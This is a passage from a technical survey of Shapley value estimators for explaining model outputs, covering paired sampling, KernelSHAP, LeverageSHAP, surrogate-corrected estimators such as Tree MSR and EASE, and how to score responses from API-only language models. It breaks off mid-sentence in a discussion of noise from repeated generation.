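The complementary pairs that help the gradient estimator also help KernelSHAP. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that pairing makes the regression fit the odd and even parts of $v$ separately. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values, and with pairing, errors from the even part cancel exactly in every sample.

This removes all the error from interactions between two features. If features $i$ and $j$ add something to the output only when both are present, their interaction is proportional to $z_iz_j$. The difference between a coalition and its complement is then proportional to

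$$z_iz_j-(1-z_i)(1-z_j)=z_i+z_j-1,$$

which is linear in the switches, so a linear fit captures it exactly. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired KernelSHAP returns the exact Shapley values for any model without interactions among three or more features, provided the coalitions determine a unique fit. A suitable choice of $d-1$ coalitions, their complements and the two end masks is enough, for a total of $2d$ queries.

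In the running example, take {1} and {2} with their complements {2, 3} and {1, 3}. The query of {2} alone would give feature 2 a score of 0. The query of {1, 3} returns 2, which would give feature 2 a score of 4, since the total is 6. Least squares gives it a score of 2. Both queries for feature 1 give a score of 2, which leaves 2 for feature 3.

Permutation sampling can similarly use each order together with its reverse. The order 1, 2, 3 gives (2, 0, 4) and its reverse gives (2, 4, 0), which average to (2, 2, 2). If interactions involve at most two features, averaging any one order with its reverse gives the exact Shapley values. This also provides a test for more complicated interactions that takes few queries. If two different orders, each averaged with its reverse, give different scores, the model must have an interaction among at least three features.

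Unlike paired KernelSHAP, paired permutation sampling is also exact for a group of features that interact only in pairs and only with each other, however the other features interact. Mayer and Wüthrich show this in an example with five features, where the first two form such a group. One order and its reverse gave the first feature its exact score of −0.8153, while KernelSHAP with 100 random pairs gave −0.8593. For the fourth feature, which belongs to a three-way interaction, the single pair of orders gave 1.48 instead of 0.60.

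Each pair takes two queries, so pairing doesn't always improve precision for a given number of queries. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that $n$ pairs are at least as precise as $n$ single coalitions in large samples, but the pairs use twice as many queries. For KernelSHAP, the large-sample variance is the sum of a part due to odd residuals and a part due to even ones. With the same number of queries, pairing removes the even part but halves the number of independent draws, which doubles the odd part. Pairing therefore reduces the variance only if the even part is larger than the odd part in the unpaired estimator.

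*Improving KernelSHAP* states in an appendix that pairing lowers the variance of every score of the unbiased version for every value function. The proof only covers an intermediate average, and the statement doesn't hold for the scores. For example, with three features and $v=z_1-z_2$, the model ignores feature 3, but the estimate of its score has a variance of 2/3 with one pair and 1/3 with two independent coalitions.

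Real models usually have large even parts, and in Covert and Lee's experiments, pairing reduced the number of samples that KernelSHAP needed by factors of 12.7 for census data, 7.4 for bank marketing, 13.7 for credit and 2.5 for gene expression. These sample counts include both coalitions of each pair.

### LeverageSHAP

KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to $\mu(S)$ because the objective is then a simple average over the sample, but this is not necessarily the best use of queries. Musco and Witter's LeverageSHAP, from *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, uses statistical leverage scores instead. A data point's leverage score measures how strongly the point can influence a least-squares fit. Sampling in proportion to leverage makes the sample unlikely to miss a point the fit depends on.

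Computing leverage scores normally requires the whole data matrix, which here has $2^d-2$ rows. For the Shapley regression, there is a short formula. The total of the scores is fixed, so only changes that add up to zero matter. For such changes, a mask of size $s$ can be replaced by the vector with entries $z_i-s/d$, whose squared length is

$$s\Bigl(1-\frac sd\Bigr)^2+(d-s)\Bigl(\frac sd\Bigr)^2=\frac{s(d-s)}{d}.$$

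The regression weighs every direction of change equally, with the factor $(d-1)/d$. The leverage of coalition $S$ is therefore

$$\ell(S)=\mu(S)\cdot\frac{s(d-s)}{d}\cdot\frac{d}{d-1}=\frac{1}{\binom ds}.$$

The leverage scores of the $\binom ds$ coalitions of size $s$ add up to 1 for every size. To sample by leverage, the explainer therefore picks a size uniformly from 1 to $d-1$ and then picks uniformly among the coalitions of that size. The gradient estimator uses the same probabilities. LeverageSHAP then adjusts the weights so that the fit still targets the Shapley values.

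The difference is large when there are many features. With 100 features, KernelSHAP draws coalitions of size 1 or 99 about 20% of the time and coalitions of size 50 0.4% of the time. LeverageSHAP draws them 2% and 1% of the time, respectively.

Musco and Witter prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regression objective is within a factor $1+\epsilon$ of its minimum after

$$O\Bigl(d\log\frac d\delta+\frac{d}{\epsilon\delta}\Bigr)$$

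queries on average. For a fixed accuracy, this grows only slightly faster than the number of features, whereas exact computation takes $2^d$ queries. But the guarantee concerns how well the fit does, not the scores. Let $R$ be the minimum of the objective. Because the regression weighs all directions equally, the guarantee implies

$$\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\le\epsilon\,\frac{d}{d-1}\,R.$$

The scores are therefore accurate if a linear function of the switches fits the model's outputs well. In the running example, $R=16/3$, so $\epsilon=0.1$ guarantees a squared error of at most 0.8. If the features interact strongly and the Shapley values are small, the permitted error can be larger than the scores.

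According to Musco and Witter, LeverageSHAP's advantage over KernelSHAP is greatest when there are many features relative to the number of queries, or when the values $v(S)$ are noisy. Noise is common because many explainers estimate each $v(S)$ by averaging over a few random replacements.

### Leverage weights in Owen sampling

Liu and colleagues combine leverage scores with Owen sampling in a preprint dated December 1, 2026. Ordinary Owen sampling rarely visits very small or very large coalitions except near the ends of the diagonal. With 15 features and $t=1/2$, for example, 82% of the coalitions drawn from the other 14 features have between five and nine members. Their method changes this as follows:

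1. Place 11 equally spaced values of $t$ between 0 and 1 (21 if there are at least 20 features), and compute the slopes at the two ends exactly.
2. Divide about $5d$ coalitions among the interior values, with the most near $t=1/2$.
3. At each value, divide the coalitions among the sizes $s$ in proportion to $t^s(1-t)^{d-1-s}$. This is the probability of one particular coalition of that size, so sizes with many coalitions get no advantage.
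4. If a size receives any draws and has at most 100 coalitions, use all of them. Otherwise draw from them at random.
5. Weight the marginal contributions to allow for step 3, average them at each $t$, and integrate with Simpson's rule.

The weights in step 5 would be correct if the number of coalitions of each size matched the proportions in step 3. Rounding small numbers to zero or using every coalition of some sizes breaks this match. Liu and colleagues prove that the result is an unbiased estimate of a semivalue, an average of marginal contributions that can weight coalition sizes differently from the Shapley value. This semivalue gives the most weight to the smallest and largest coalitions.

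In the earlier example where the output is 1 only if three features are all present, the method's default settings give every feature at least 0.43 instead of its Shapley value of 1/3. The scores then add up to at least 1.3, although the output rises by only 1. Repeating the procedure and averaging the results doesn't remove the excess. Liu and colleagues need only a ranking of the features, so they don't correct the total.

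They tested the method on global feature importance, for which $v(S)$ is the performance of a model retrained on the features in $S$. Computing each $v(S)$ requires a training run and access to the training data, so the tests didn't involve explaining a single output through queries. They removed features in order of importance, retrained the model after each removal and added up the losses in performance, giving each loss 0.8 times the weight of the one before.

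On material-strength data with 15 features, the method scored 0.5319 with LightGBM, a tree-based model, against 0.5320 for exact Shapley values, and took 14.7 seconds instead of 11.6 minutes. On census-income data with 11 features, it scored 0.0732 against 0.0700. On crime data with 121 features, exact computation wasn't feasible. The method scored 0.2014 with LightGBM, against 0.2033 for ShapG, a method that considers only related features together. With a neural network, it scored 0.2409 against ShapG's 0.2378.

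These results support using the method to rank features when each value takes a lot of computation, but they don't show that it estimates Shapley values accurately. Liu and colleagues could compute exact Shapley values in four settings, and those values gave the best ranking in only one. A ranking can therefore score higher when the estimates behind it are less accurate.

### Error bounds for the regression estimators

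*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) gave the first guarantee for KernelSHAP with a finite number of queries, analysing it together with LeverageSHAP and unbiased KernelSHAP. The framework separates how an estimator draws coalitions from how it computes scores from the model's outputs. An estimator can solve the sampled regression, as KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP do, or multiply the outputs by fixed weights, as unbiased KernelSHAP does.

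Let $p(S)$ be the probability of drawing coalition $S$, and let $r(S)$ be its residual when the scores are the exact Shapley values. Define

$$\gamma=\frac{d}{d-1}\sum_{0<|S|<d}\frac{\ell(S)}{p(S)}\,\mu(S)\,r(S)^2,\qquad\eta=\max_S\frac{\ell(S)}{p(S)}.$$

The regression estimators have a total error $\|\hat\phi-\phi\|$ below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

$$O\Bigl(\frac{\gamma}{\delta\epsilon^2}+\eta\log\frac d\delta\Bigr)$$

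queries. For fixed weights, the term with $\eta$ disappears, but $\gamma$ contains the outputs themselves, measured from $v(\emptyset)$, instead of the residuals. This explains why unbiased KernelSHAP did so badly in Covert and Lee's experiments: its error depends on everything in $v$, including the linear part that regression removes.

The fixed-weight version improves if the explainer first subtracts an equal share of the total, $(v(N)-v(\emptyset))/d$, from the coalition's value for each feature in the coalition. This control variate depends only on coalition size, and Chen and colleagues found that it reduced the error in practice.

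The ratio $\ell(S)/p(S)$ shows how much a squared residual adds to the required number of queries. Chen and colleagues also propose a third way of sampling, with probabilities proportional to the geometric mean of the KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP weights. It draws size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$, which is also the choice that minimises the average squared weight of the gradient estimator. For 100 features, the ratios are:

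| Sampling method | Probability of size $s$ | Ratio at sizes 1 and 99 | Ratio at sizes 10 and 90 | Ratio at size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | proportional to $1/(s(d-s))$ | 10 | 93 | 259 |
| Geometric mean | proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$ | 28 | 85 | 142 |
| LeverageSHAP | equal for all sizes | 99 | 99 | 99 |

KernelSHAP is best if the linear fit fails mainly for very small or very large coalitions, and LeverageSHAP is best if it fails mainly for medium-sized ones. $\eta$ grows as $d\log d$ for KernelSHAP and as $d$ for LeverageSHAP and the geometric mean. KernelSHAP's bound is therefore larger than the other two by a factor of about $\log d$ in the worst case, but in favourable cases it can be smaller than LeverageSHAP's by a factor of about $d/\log d$. The geometric mean is never worse than LeverageSHAP by more than a constant factor, and can be better by a factor of $\sqrt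 d$.

Chen and colleagues tested paired versions of the estimators on XGBoost models, for which fast exact algorithms exist. Solving the regression usually gave smaller errors than fixed weights for the same number of samples. LeverageSHAP's sampling was slightly better than the geometric mean and more clearly better than KernelSHAP's. Regression requires more computation because the time to solve it grows with the square of the number of features, which made a noticeable difference on small colour images with 3,072 features.

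An explainer can't use these bounds to choose a query budget, because $\gamma$ depends on residuals that only an exact computation would reveal. The bounds are useful for choosing between sampling methods, while Covert and Lee's rule is more useful for deciding when to stop. Bounds for unbiased estimators are still improving. *Provably Adaptive Linear Approximation for the Shapley Value and Beyond* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) shows that existing unbiased algorithms need fewer queries than earlier analyses established.

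### ControlSHAP

Goldwasser and Hooker's ControlSHAP adds a control variate to permutation sampling or KernelSHAP, again in the form of a simple function $g$ with known Shapley values. The explainer estimates the scores of $g$ and of the model from the same coalitions or orders. The error in the estimate for $g$ is known exactly, so the explainer can subtract a multiple of it:

$$\hat\phi_i^{\,\text{control}}=\hat\phi_i(f)-c\,\bigl(\hat\phi_i(g)-\phi_i(g)\bigr).$$

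The best multiple $c$ is the covariance of the two estimates divided by the variance of the estimate for $g$. If their correlation is $\rho$, the variance falls to $1-\rho^2$ times its original value. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, the same reduction as making about five times as many queries. The explainer has to estimate $c$, and using the same samples to do so introduces a small bias.

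ControlSHAP uses a Taylor approximation of the model around the explicand as $g$. The approximation doesn't have to be accurate far from the explicand. For the running example $f=2x_1+4x_2x_3^2$, the second-order approximation at (1, 1, 1) gives 4 at the baseline instead of 0. Feature 2's marginal contribution in $g$ is −4 if it comes before feature 3 and 4 if it comes after, so its Shapley value in $g$ is 0. In the model, the contributions are 0 and 4, respectively. The contributions in $g$ and in the model are perfectly correlated, and with $c=1/2$ the corrected estimate for feature 2 is 2 for every feature order.

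With a fixed baseline, a first-order approximation would not help, because the marginal contributions of a linear function never vary and permutation sampling already estimates its scores exactly, leaving no error to subtract. The same applies to a second-order approximation when the explainer uses paired sampling, which is already exact for interactions between two features. ControlSHAP is more useful with marginal removal, where the random replacement values add variance that pairing doesn't remove.

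The large variance reductions that Goldwasser and Hooker measured took almost no extra computation, but this depends on white-box access to the model, which makes derivatives readily available. With query-only access, finite differences need about $d$ extra queries for a first-order approximation and on the order of $d^2$ for a second-order one. For a model with 100 features, the second-order approximation would need more than 5,000 queries, which could instead be used to sample about 50 more random orders.

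## Accuracy for the same number of queries

For the same number of queries, an estimator that computes marginal contributions can be more accurate than one that uses every query for all the features. The error of plain sample reuse depends on the size of the model's outputs, while the error of a marginal-contribution method depends on how much the output changes when one feature is added. In published tests on tabular data, marginal contributions gave much smaller errors. The most accurate estimators fit a surrogate model to the outputs and then reuse every query to correct the surrogate's Shapley values.

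### Comparing the variances

Suppose an explainer queries the empty and full masks once and has $n$ queries left. Sample reuse here means the gradient estimator from the proxy space, which draws coalition sizes uniformly from 1 to $d-1$, with a constant subtracted from every output. Let $M^2$ be the average squared output after the subtraction, and assume that it is the same for every coalition size, with or without feature $i$. With $H=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{d-1}$, the variance of feature $i$'s score is about

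$$\frac{2(d-1)H}{d}\cdot\frac{M^2}{n}.$$

Permutation sampling gets one marginal contribution per feature from every $d-1$ queries. If feature $i$'s marginal contributions have variance $\sigma_i^2$ over random orders, the variance of its score is

$$\frac{(d-1)\,\sigma_i^2}{n}.$$

Sample reuse is therefore more accurate only if

$$\sigma_i^2>\frac{2H}{d}\,M^2.$$

With 100 features, $2H/d$ is about 0.10, so the standard deviation of the marginal contributions has to be at least about a third of $M$. With 1,000 features, $2H/d$ falls to about 0.015, which lowers this threshold, but marginal contributions usually shrink as well when more features share the same total.

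The comparison depends heavily on the constant subtracted from the model's outputs. If a classifier's outputs stay between 0.8 and 1.0, subtracting 0.9 reduces $M^2$ from about 0.8 to at most 0.01.

### Models that favour each approach

Additive models are the worst case for sample reuse. Suppose 50 of 100 features add 0.02 each to the output and the other 50 add nothing. A single feature order gives all the scores exactly with 101 queries, and regression can be exact with the same number.

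Sample reuse with ½ subtracted has a typical error of 0.013 per score after 10,000 queries, so its scores can't reliably separate the useful features from the useless ones. Subtracting the average output for each coalition size reduces the typical error to 0.001, which is still 5% of a useful feature's score.

For a model that returns only 0 or 1, which method has the lower total variance depends on how often the output flips as the features switch on in a random order. Each flip gives one feature a marginal contribution of 1 or −1, and subtracting ½ from the output makes $M^2=\frac14$. If no single feature dominates, sample reuse has the lower total variance when the average number of flips exceeds about $H/2$, which is 2.6 for 100 features.

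When a classifier has 100 equally important features and its output flips only once, from 0 to 1, the standard error after $n$ queries is about $1/\sqrt n$ for permutation sampling and $1.6/\sqrt n$ for sample reuse. If the output flips ten times, the standard error for permutation sampling rises to about $3.1/\sqrt n$, and sample reuse is the better choice.

Sample reuse can also produce unbiased scores when the budget is too small for even one order, but they can be too noisy to use. An explainer with 5,000 queries can't complete an order of the 268,203 input numbers of an Inception V3 image. Sample reuse would still score every number, but for a model that returns 0 or 1, the standard error would be about 0.036, nearly 10,000 times the average score if the output rises by 1. Grouping the pixels into regions would help far more than changing the estimator.

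### Tests of sample reuse against marginal contributions

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) compared the two approaches directly in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*. They use the term "maximum sample reuse" for estimators that update every score with every query. Their general formula gives the same weights as the gradient estimator when coalition sizes are uniform.

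They used eight tabular datasets and a fixed baseline. Four datasets had 12 to 16 features. There the model was a neural network, and the researchers computed exact Shapley values by querying every coalition. The other four had 30 to 101 features, and the model was a random forest, for which they had a fast exact algorithm. Each method had 40 queries per feature. The error measure is

$$\frac{\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2}{\|\phi\|^2},$$

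so a value of 0.01 means that the error is 10% as long as the vector of true scores.

| Estimator | Approach | 12 to 16 features | 30 to 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELS | sample reuse | 0.150 | 0.254 |
| ARM | sample reuse | 0.0825 | 0.154 |
| OFA | sample reuse | 0.0315 | 0.0602 |
| Weighted sampling lift | one marginal contribution at a time | 0.0106 | 0.00637 |
| Permutation sampling | marginal contributions along an order | 0.00605 | 0.00268 |
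| Linear MSR | linear surrogate and sample reuse | 0.000734 | 0.000323 |
| Tree MSR | tree surrogate and sample reuse | 0.000175 | 0.0000889 |

OFA is the most accurate of the three plain reuse estimators, but its error is about five times that of permutation sampling on the smaller datasets and 22 times on the larger ones. Sampling one marginal contribution at a time gives about twice the error of permutation sampling, as expected, because it uses about twice as many queries per marginal contribution.

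The results contradict the idea that marginal contributions are less accurate because they waste information, but sample reuse could still have an advantage on other models. OFA and GELS can estimate a whole family of values, so their sampling isn't designed specifically for the Shapley value. The very small errors of Linear MSR also suggest that the models were close to additive on these inputs, which favours marginal contributions. The ranking could differ for an image classifier with strong interactions between patches.

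### Fitting a surrogate and correcting it

Linear MSR and Tree MSR are versions of Regression MSR, which Witter and colleagues propose. Regression MSR learns a surrogate $g(S)$ from the queries to use as the control variate, instead of choosing one in advance. The reuse weights then apply only to the residuals $v(S)-g(S)$, so the variance depends on the squared residuals instead of the squared outputs.

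In the running example, $v=2z_1+4z_2z_3$. Suppose the surrogate includes the interaction but underestimates its size, so that $g=2z_1+3z_2z_3$. The Shapley values of $g$ are (2, 1.5, 1.5). Among the partly filled masks, the residual is 1 for {2, 3} and zero for the others. The reuse weights turn these residuals into an average correction of (0, 0.5, 0.5), which gives the correct scores of (2, 2, 2). The variance per query falls from 14.7 to 0.56 for feature 1 and from 6.7 to 0.14 for features 2 and 3.

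The surrogate must have Shapley values that are easy to compute. For a linear surrogate they are just the coefficients. For a tree fitted to masks, each leaf can be treated separately. Suppose the path to a leaf with value $c$ requires $r$ features to be on and $l$ features to be off. In a random order, a required feature raises the leaf's contribution from 0 to $c$ if it comes after all the other required features and before all the excluded ones. Its Shapley value for that leaf is therefore

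$$c\,\frac{(r-1)!\,l!}{(r+l)!},$$

and by the same reasoning an excluded feature gets

$$-c\,\frac{r!\,(l-1)!}{(r+l)!}.$$

Adding these amounts over all leaves and trees of an ensemble gives the ensemble's exact Shapley values without further queries. Tree MSR fits the ensemble with XGBoost and draws coalition sizes with the same probabilities as the geometric-mean sampling of Chen and colleagues.

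### Cross-fitting

Fitting and correcting the surrogate on the same queries creates a bias. A flexible tree ensemble can match the queried outputs closely, which makes its residuals there smaller than elsewhere. If it matched them perfectly, the correction would be zero, however badly the ensemble predicted the remaining coalitions. Cross-fitting avoids this without extra queries:

1. Divide the queries into $k$ parts. Witter and colleagues use ten.
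2. For each part, fit a surrogate to the other parts and compute its Shapley values.
3. Correct them with the residuals on the part left out.
4. Average the $k$ sets of corrected scores.

Each surrogate is corrected with outputs that were not used to fit it, so the estimates are unbiased. With independent draws, after $k^2d/(\epsilon\delta)$ queries, the total squared error is at most $\epsilon$ times a weighted sum of squared residuals, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound gets worse as the number of parts $k$ grows, with $k^2$ reaching 100 for ten parts, even though each surrogate is then fitted to more data. It is probably far from tight.

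If the explainer never queries the same coalition twice, the left-out coalitions are always new to the surrogate. Their residuals therefore tend to be larger than the average over all coalitions, which include some the surrogate was trained on. To account for this, the researchers' program includes the exact residuals for the training coalitions and uses the left-out coalitions to represent only those the surrogate has not seen.

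Cross-fitting improves accuracy mostly when the surrogates are trees. Witter and colleagues compared results with and without it on 112 combinations of a dataset and a type of value, including Shapley and Banzhaf values. Cross-fitting was more accurate in 90 combinations with trees but in only 53 with linear surrogates. Without it, the trees' error was typically 1.8 times as large, but the computation was 2.6 to 9.9 times faster. The extra computation is easy to justify when each query is slow or expensive.

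With a linear surrogate and no cross-fitting, the method turns out to be LeverageSHAP. The gradient estimator's weight for feature $i$ can be written as

$$w_i(S)=\frac{d(d-1)}{s(d-s)}\Bigl(z_i-\frac sd\Bigr).$$

The residuals of LeverageSHAP's least-squares fit, multiplied by these same weights, sum to exactly zero, so the correction is zero. LeverageSHAP is therefore the gradient estimator with a linear surrogate fitted to the same queries.

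### Errors by dataset

Witter and colleagues also report errors for each dataset, again with 40 queries per feature. The table gives the mean relative squared error in millionths, so 10,000 means an error of 0.01.

| Dataset | Features | Queries | Permutation sampling | KernelSHAP | LeverageSHAP | Linear MSR | Tree MSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 480 | 4,260 | 1,570 | 543 | 829 | 17.4 |
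| Forest Fires | 13 | 520 | 233 | 69.5 | 78.7 | 55.4 | 29.4 |
| Real Estate | 15 | 600 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Bike Sharing | 16 | 640 | 5,870 | 2,810 | 1,910 | 2,200 | 620 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 1,200 | 1,070 | 2,300 | 973 | 1,030 | 314 |
| Independent | 60 | 2,400 | 274 | 150 | 78.9 | 95.4 | 70.6 |
| NHANES | 79 | 3,160 | 26.7 | 13.1 | 9.29 | 8.37 | 0.033 |
| Communities | 101 | 4,040 | 103 | 91.5 | 64.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 |
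| Mean | | | 1,480 | 876 | 457 | 535 | 135 |

Tree MSR has the lowest error on every dataset except Real Estate, where all the errors are negligible. Its mean error is 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's and 11 times lower than permutation sampling's. Linear MSR and LeverageSHAP perform about equally well, as expected, because the two methods are closely related.

The permutation sampler in this table comes from the SHAP library and runs each order both forwards and backwards. This probably explains why its average error on the four larger datasets is 0.00037, compared with 0.0027 for ordinary permutation sampling in the previous table.

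Tree MSR has an advantage on the four larger datasets because the model it imitates is itself an ensemble of trees. On NHANES, its error is about 280 times lower than LeverageSHAP's. The neural networks are a fairer test. With them, Tree MSR still does best on three of those four datasets, and its error on Adult is 31 times lower than LeverageSHAP's.

The practical benefit is smaller than these ratios suggest. After taking square roots, the typical error is about 4% of the length of the score vector for permutation sampling and 1% for Tree MSR. Someone who only wants to find the few most important features may not notice the difference. Tree MSR is more useful for comparing features of similar importance, or for reaching the same accuracy with fewer queries.

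The best method also depends on the number of queries. With few queries per feature, the trees have too little data, and Witter and colleagues found that Tree MSR did worse than KernelSHAP. With more queries, the trees keep getting better at predicting the outputs, whereas a linear surrogate soon stops improving because it can represent only linear functions. Tree MSR also performed well when the researchers added random noise to the outputs.

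### ProxySHAP and interactions between features

In May 2026, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, extended the approach to groups of features. Their method, ProxySHAP, also fits trees to the queried outputs and can correct them with sample reuse. For two features, the Shapley interaction is a weighted average, over coalitions $T$ that contain neither, of

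$$v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T).$$

In the running example, this is 4 for features 2 and 3 and 0 for the other pairs. The Shapley values alone, (2, 2, 2), don't show that feature 1 acts independently and the other two act only together.

Thies and colleagues derive a formula that computes each such interaction from a tree ensemble in time proportional to the number of tree nodes. ProxySPEX, an earlier method that also fits trees, has a running time that can grow exponentially with tree depth. It also returns the interactions of the fitted trees without correcting them, so its answers can still be wrong even after it has queried every coalition.

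The correction isn't always worthwhile for interactions. With uniformly drawn coalition sizes and outputs of at most $B$ in absolute value, Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of sample reuse after $n$ queries is at most of order

$$\frac{B^2\log d}{n}\quad\text{for single features},\qquad\frac{B^2d^{\,k-1}}{n}\quad\text{for groups of }k\ge2\text{ features}.$$

With 100 features and 10,000 queries, $d^{k-1}/n$ is 0.01 for pairs and 1 for triples, so noise can easily overwhelm an estimate for three features. In tests on 32 tabular datasets, the correction improved estimates of Shapley values and, with enough queries, of many pairwise interactions, but it often worsened estimates of higher-order interactions. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when $n$ is much larger than $d^{k-1}$.

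In reported experiments on 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, which estimates interactions by regression. ProxySHAP's main advance is in estimating interactions. For the Shapley values of single features, it is close to Tree MSR without cross-fitting, since it normally fits and corrects the trees with the same queries.

### Choosing the surrogate and the queries together

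Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many apparently different estimators share the same main source of error. With enough queries, each behaves almost as if it subtracted a fixed function $h$ from the outputs and applied reuse weights to the rest. Its mean squared error is then approximately

$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{Var}\Bigl[w_i(S)\bigl(v(S)-h(S)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

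where $w_i$ is the reuse weight for the estimator's way of drawing coalitions. The function $h$ depends on the estimator:

- For plain sample reuse, including unbiased KernelSHAP, $h$ is zero.
- OFA averages the outputs separately for each coalition size, with and without feature $i$, and $h$ is the true average for each of these groups.
- For KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP, $h$ is the linear function that the regression would find if it used every coalition.

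An estimator is more efficient to first order if this variance is smaller. Liu, Lee and colleagues prove that the remainder left out of this approximation becomes relatively small once the number of queries is of order $d\log^2d$ for LeverageSHAP and $d\log^4d$ for KernelSHAP. For 100 features, these expressions are about 2,100 and 45,000, before multiplying by constants that the theorem doesn't specify. The theory is therefore more useful for designing estimators than for guaranteeing accuracy with a particular number of queries.

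Their own estimator, EASE (Efficiency-Aware Surrogate-adjusted Estimator), chooses the surrogate and the sampling probabilities to minimise the estimated variance:

1. Spend 20% of the budget on a pilot sample of coalitions.
2. Fit a surrogate to the pilot outputs and choose how often to draw each coalition size, with more draws for sizes where the weighted residuals are large. Repeat both steps three times.
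3. Spend the rest of the budget using the chosen probabilities.
4. Fit the surrogate again with cross-fitting and correct it with the residuals.

Regression MSR sets its sampling probabilities in advance and weights every queried coalition equally when it fits the surrogate, whereas EASE gives more weight to coalitions whose residuals would have a larger effect on the final error.

Liu, Lee and colleagues tested whether these choices help on artificial games with 40 players and known Shapley values. When single players and pairs accounted for only a quarter of the variance in the game's coefficients, EASE had a lower error than Regression MSR at every budget. Both methods used the same linear surrogates, so the improvement came from the sampling and weighting. The gap narrowed as single players and pairs accounted for more of the variance, because the surrogate then left smaller residuals.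 EASE also beat OFA and PolySHAP, a regression method that includes interaction terms, when it used the same kind of surrogate as each competitor.

They then compared the methods on six real tasks with up to 200 queries per player. EASE with a nearly linear surrogate had the lowest error over most of that range. The improvement was clear for a vision transformer with 16 image patches and for two tasks that measured how much each US state's data helped an income model. It was smaller for random forests on the Breast Cancer, Communities and NHANES data, where Regression MSR came closest to EASE.

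For the income tasks, the reference values were estimates based on 4,000 queries per player. The controlled comparison with Regression MSR used linear surrogates, so it doesn't establish that EASE is better than Tree MSR. EASE is most promising when strong interactions remain after fitting a simple surrogate and there are too few queries to fit a more complicated one.

### GEFA's place in these comparisons

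In their abstract, Cai and colleagues compare GEFA with traditional sampling-based Shapley estimators but don't name them. These could include permutation sampling and KernelSHAP. ProxySHAP and EASE appeared after GEFA's publication in July 2025, so the original evaluation can't have included them.

Neither Witter and colleagues nor Liu, Lee and colleagues list GEFA among the methods they tested. They tested other reuse estimators, and the poor results of OFA, ARM and GELS are a reason to doubt that avoiding marginal contributions is enough to make GEFA accurate. These results don't directly measure GEFA's error, which may depend on its sampling scheme and any control variates. A direct test would compare the scores from GEFA, paired permutation sampling, LeverageSHAP and Tree MSR with exact Shapley values, using the same value function and query budget for each method.

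## Language models reached only through an API

Shapley estimators need a number for every mask, but a hosted language model returns text, which can differ even when the prompt is the same. The person running the estimator must therefore choose how to turn responses into numbers and which pieces of the prompt to treat as features. Queries can also be expensive because providers usually charge for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads or writes. Some methods save money by querying a cheaper substitute model, but their scores then describe the substitute rather than the original model.

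### Turning text into a number

If the API reveals probabilities, the explainer can measure how likely the original response remains after masking part of the prompt. For a response with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_\ell$ and a masked prompt $h_x(z)$, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the average log-probability

$$v(S)=\frac1\ell\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log P\bigl(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,h_x(z)\bigr).$$

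This score needs no repeated runs, because the model only computes the probability of a fixed text. But each token's probability also depends on the earlier tokens in the response. If the response is "Paris, the capital of France", the words after "Paris" are likely regardless of the prompt, so including them in the average dilutes the effect of masking.

The score also requires an API that can return log-probabilities for text the user supplies. Some APIs return them only for text they generate, which will usually differ from the original response once the prompt is masked. Those log-probabilities can still be enough for one-word answers. To explain a true-or-false answer from GPT-4o mini, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) subtracted the log-probability of "False" from that of "True".

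Even this limited access is unreliable. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got log-probabilities by turning reasoning off, but the returned list was empty when the user also required a fixed output format. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user on Google's forum reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash also rejected a request for log-probabilities.

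If the API doesn't return probabilities, the explainer can run each masked prompt several times and count how often the response passes a test. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that requests ten responses per mask and checks, for example, whether each one contains the word "no". The share that pass is the mask's value.

Frequencies and log-probabilities can rank features differently. A rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the log-probability, slightly more than a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, which adds 2.2. Frequencies are easier to interpret if the user cares about how often the answer changes, but they can't show changes in an answer that almost never appears.

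For longer responses, the explainer can measure the similarity between each new response and the original. Common choices are the cosine similarity of their numerical embeddings and BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that BERTScore gave the explanations closest to those from log-probabilities. In their user study of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more participants chose the BERTScore explanations as the more faithful. The study measured perceived faithfulness, since participants couldn't observe what the model used.

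Similarity scores can miss the most important change. "You should take the drug" and "You should not take the drug" share a topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be close. When a question has a definite answer, it is therefore better to test the answer itself than to measure similarity.

### Noise from repeated generation

Suppose the model gives a particular answer to a masked prompt with frequency $q$. Record each run as 1 if it gives the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Since 0 and 1 equal their own squares, the mean square is also $q$, and the variance of one run is $q-q^2=q(1-q)$. The average of $r$ independent runs therefore has variance

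$$\frac{q(1-q)}{r}.$$

With $q=0.5$ and ten runs, the variance is 0.025, so the standard error is about 0.16. Using 500 masks with ten runs each takes 5,000 calls, and the estimated value for each mask could still easily be off by 0.16.

Repeating each mask is usually a poor use of those calls. For the estimator that updates every feature with every query, the variance of a score is roughly proportional to

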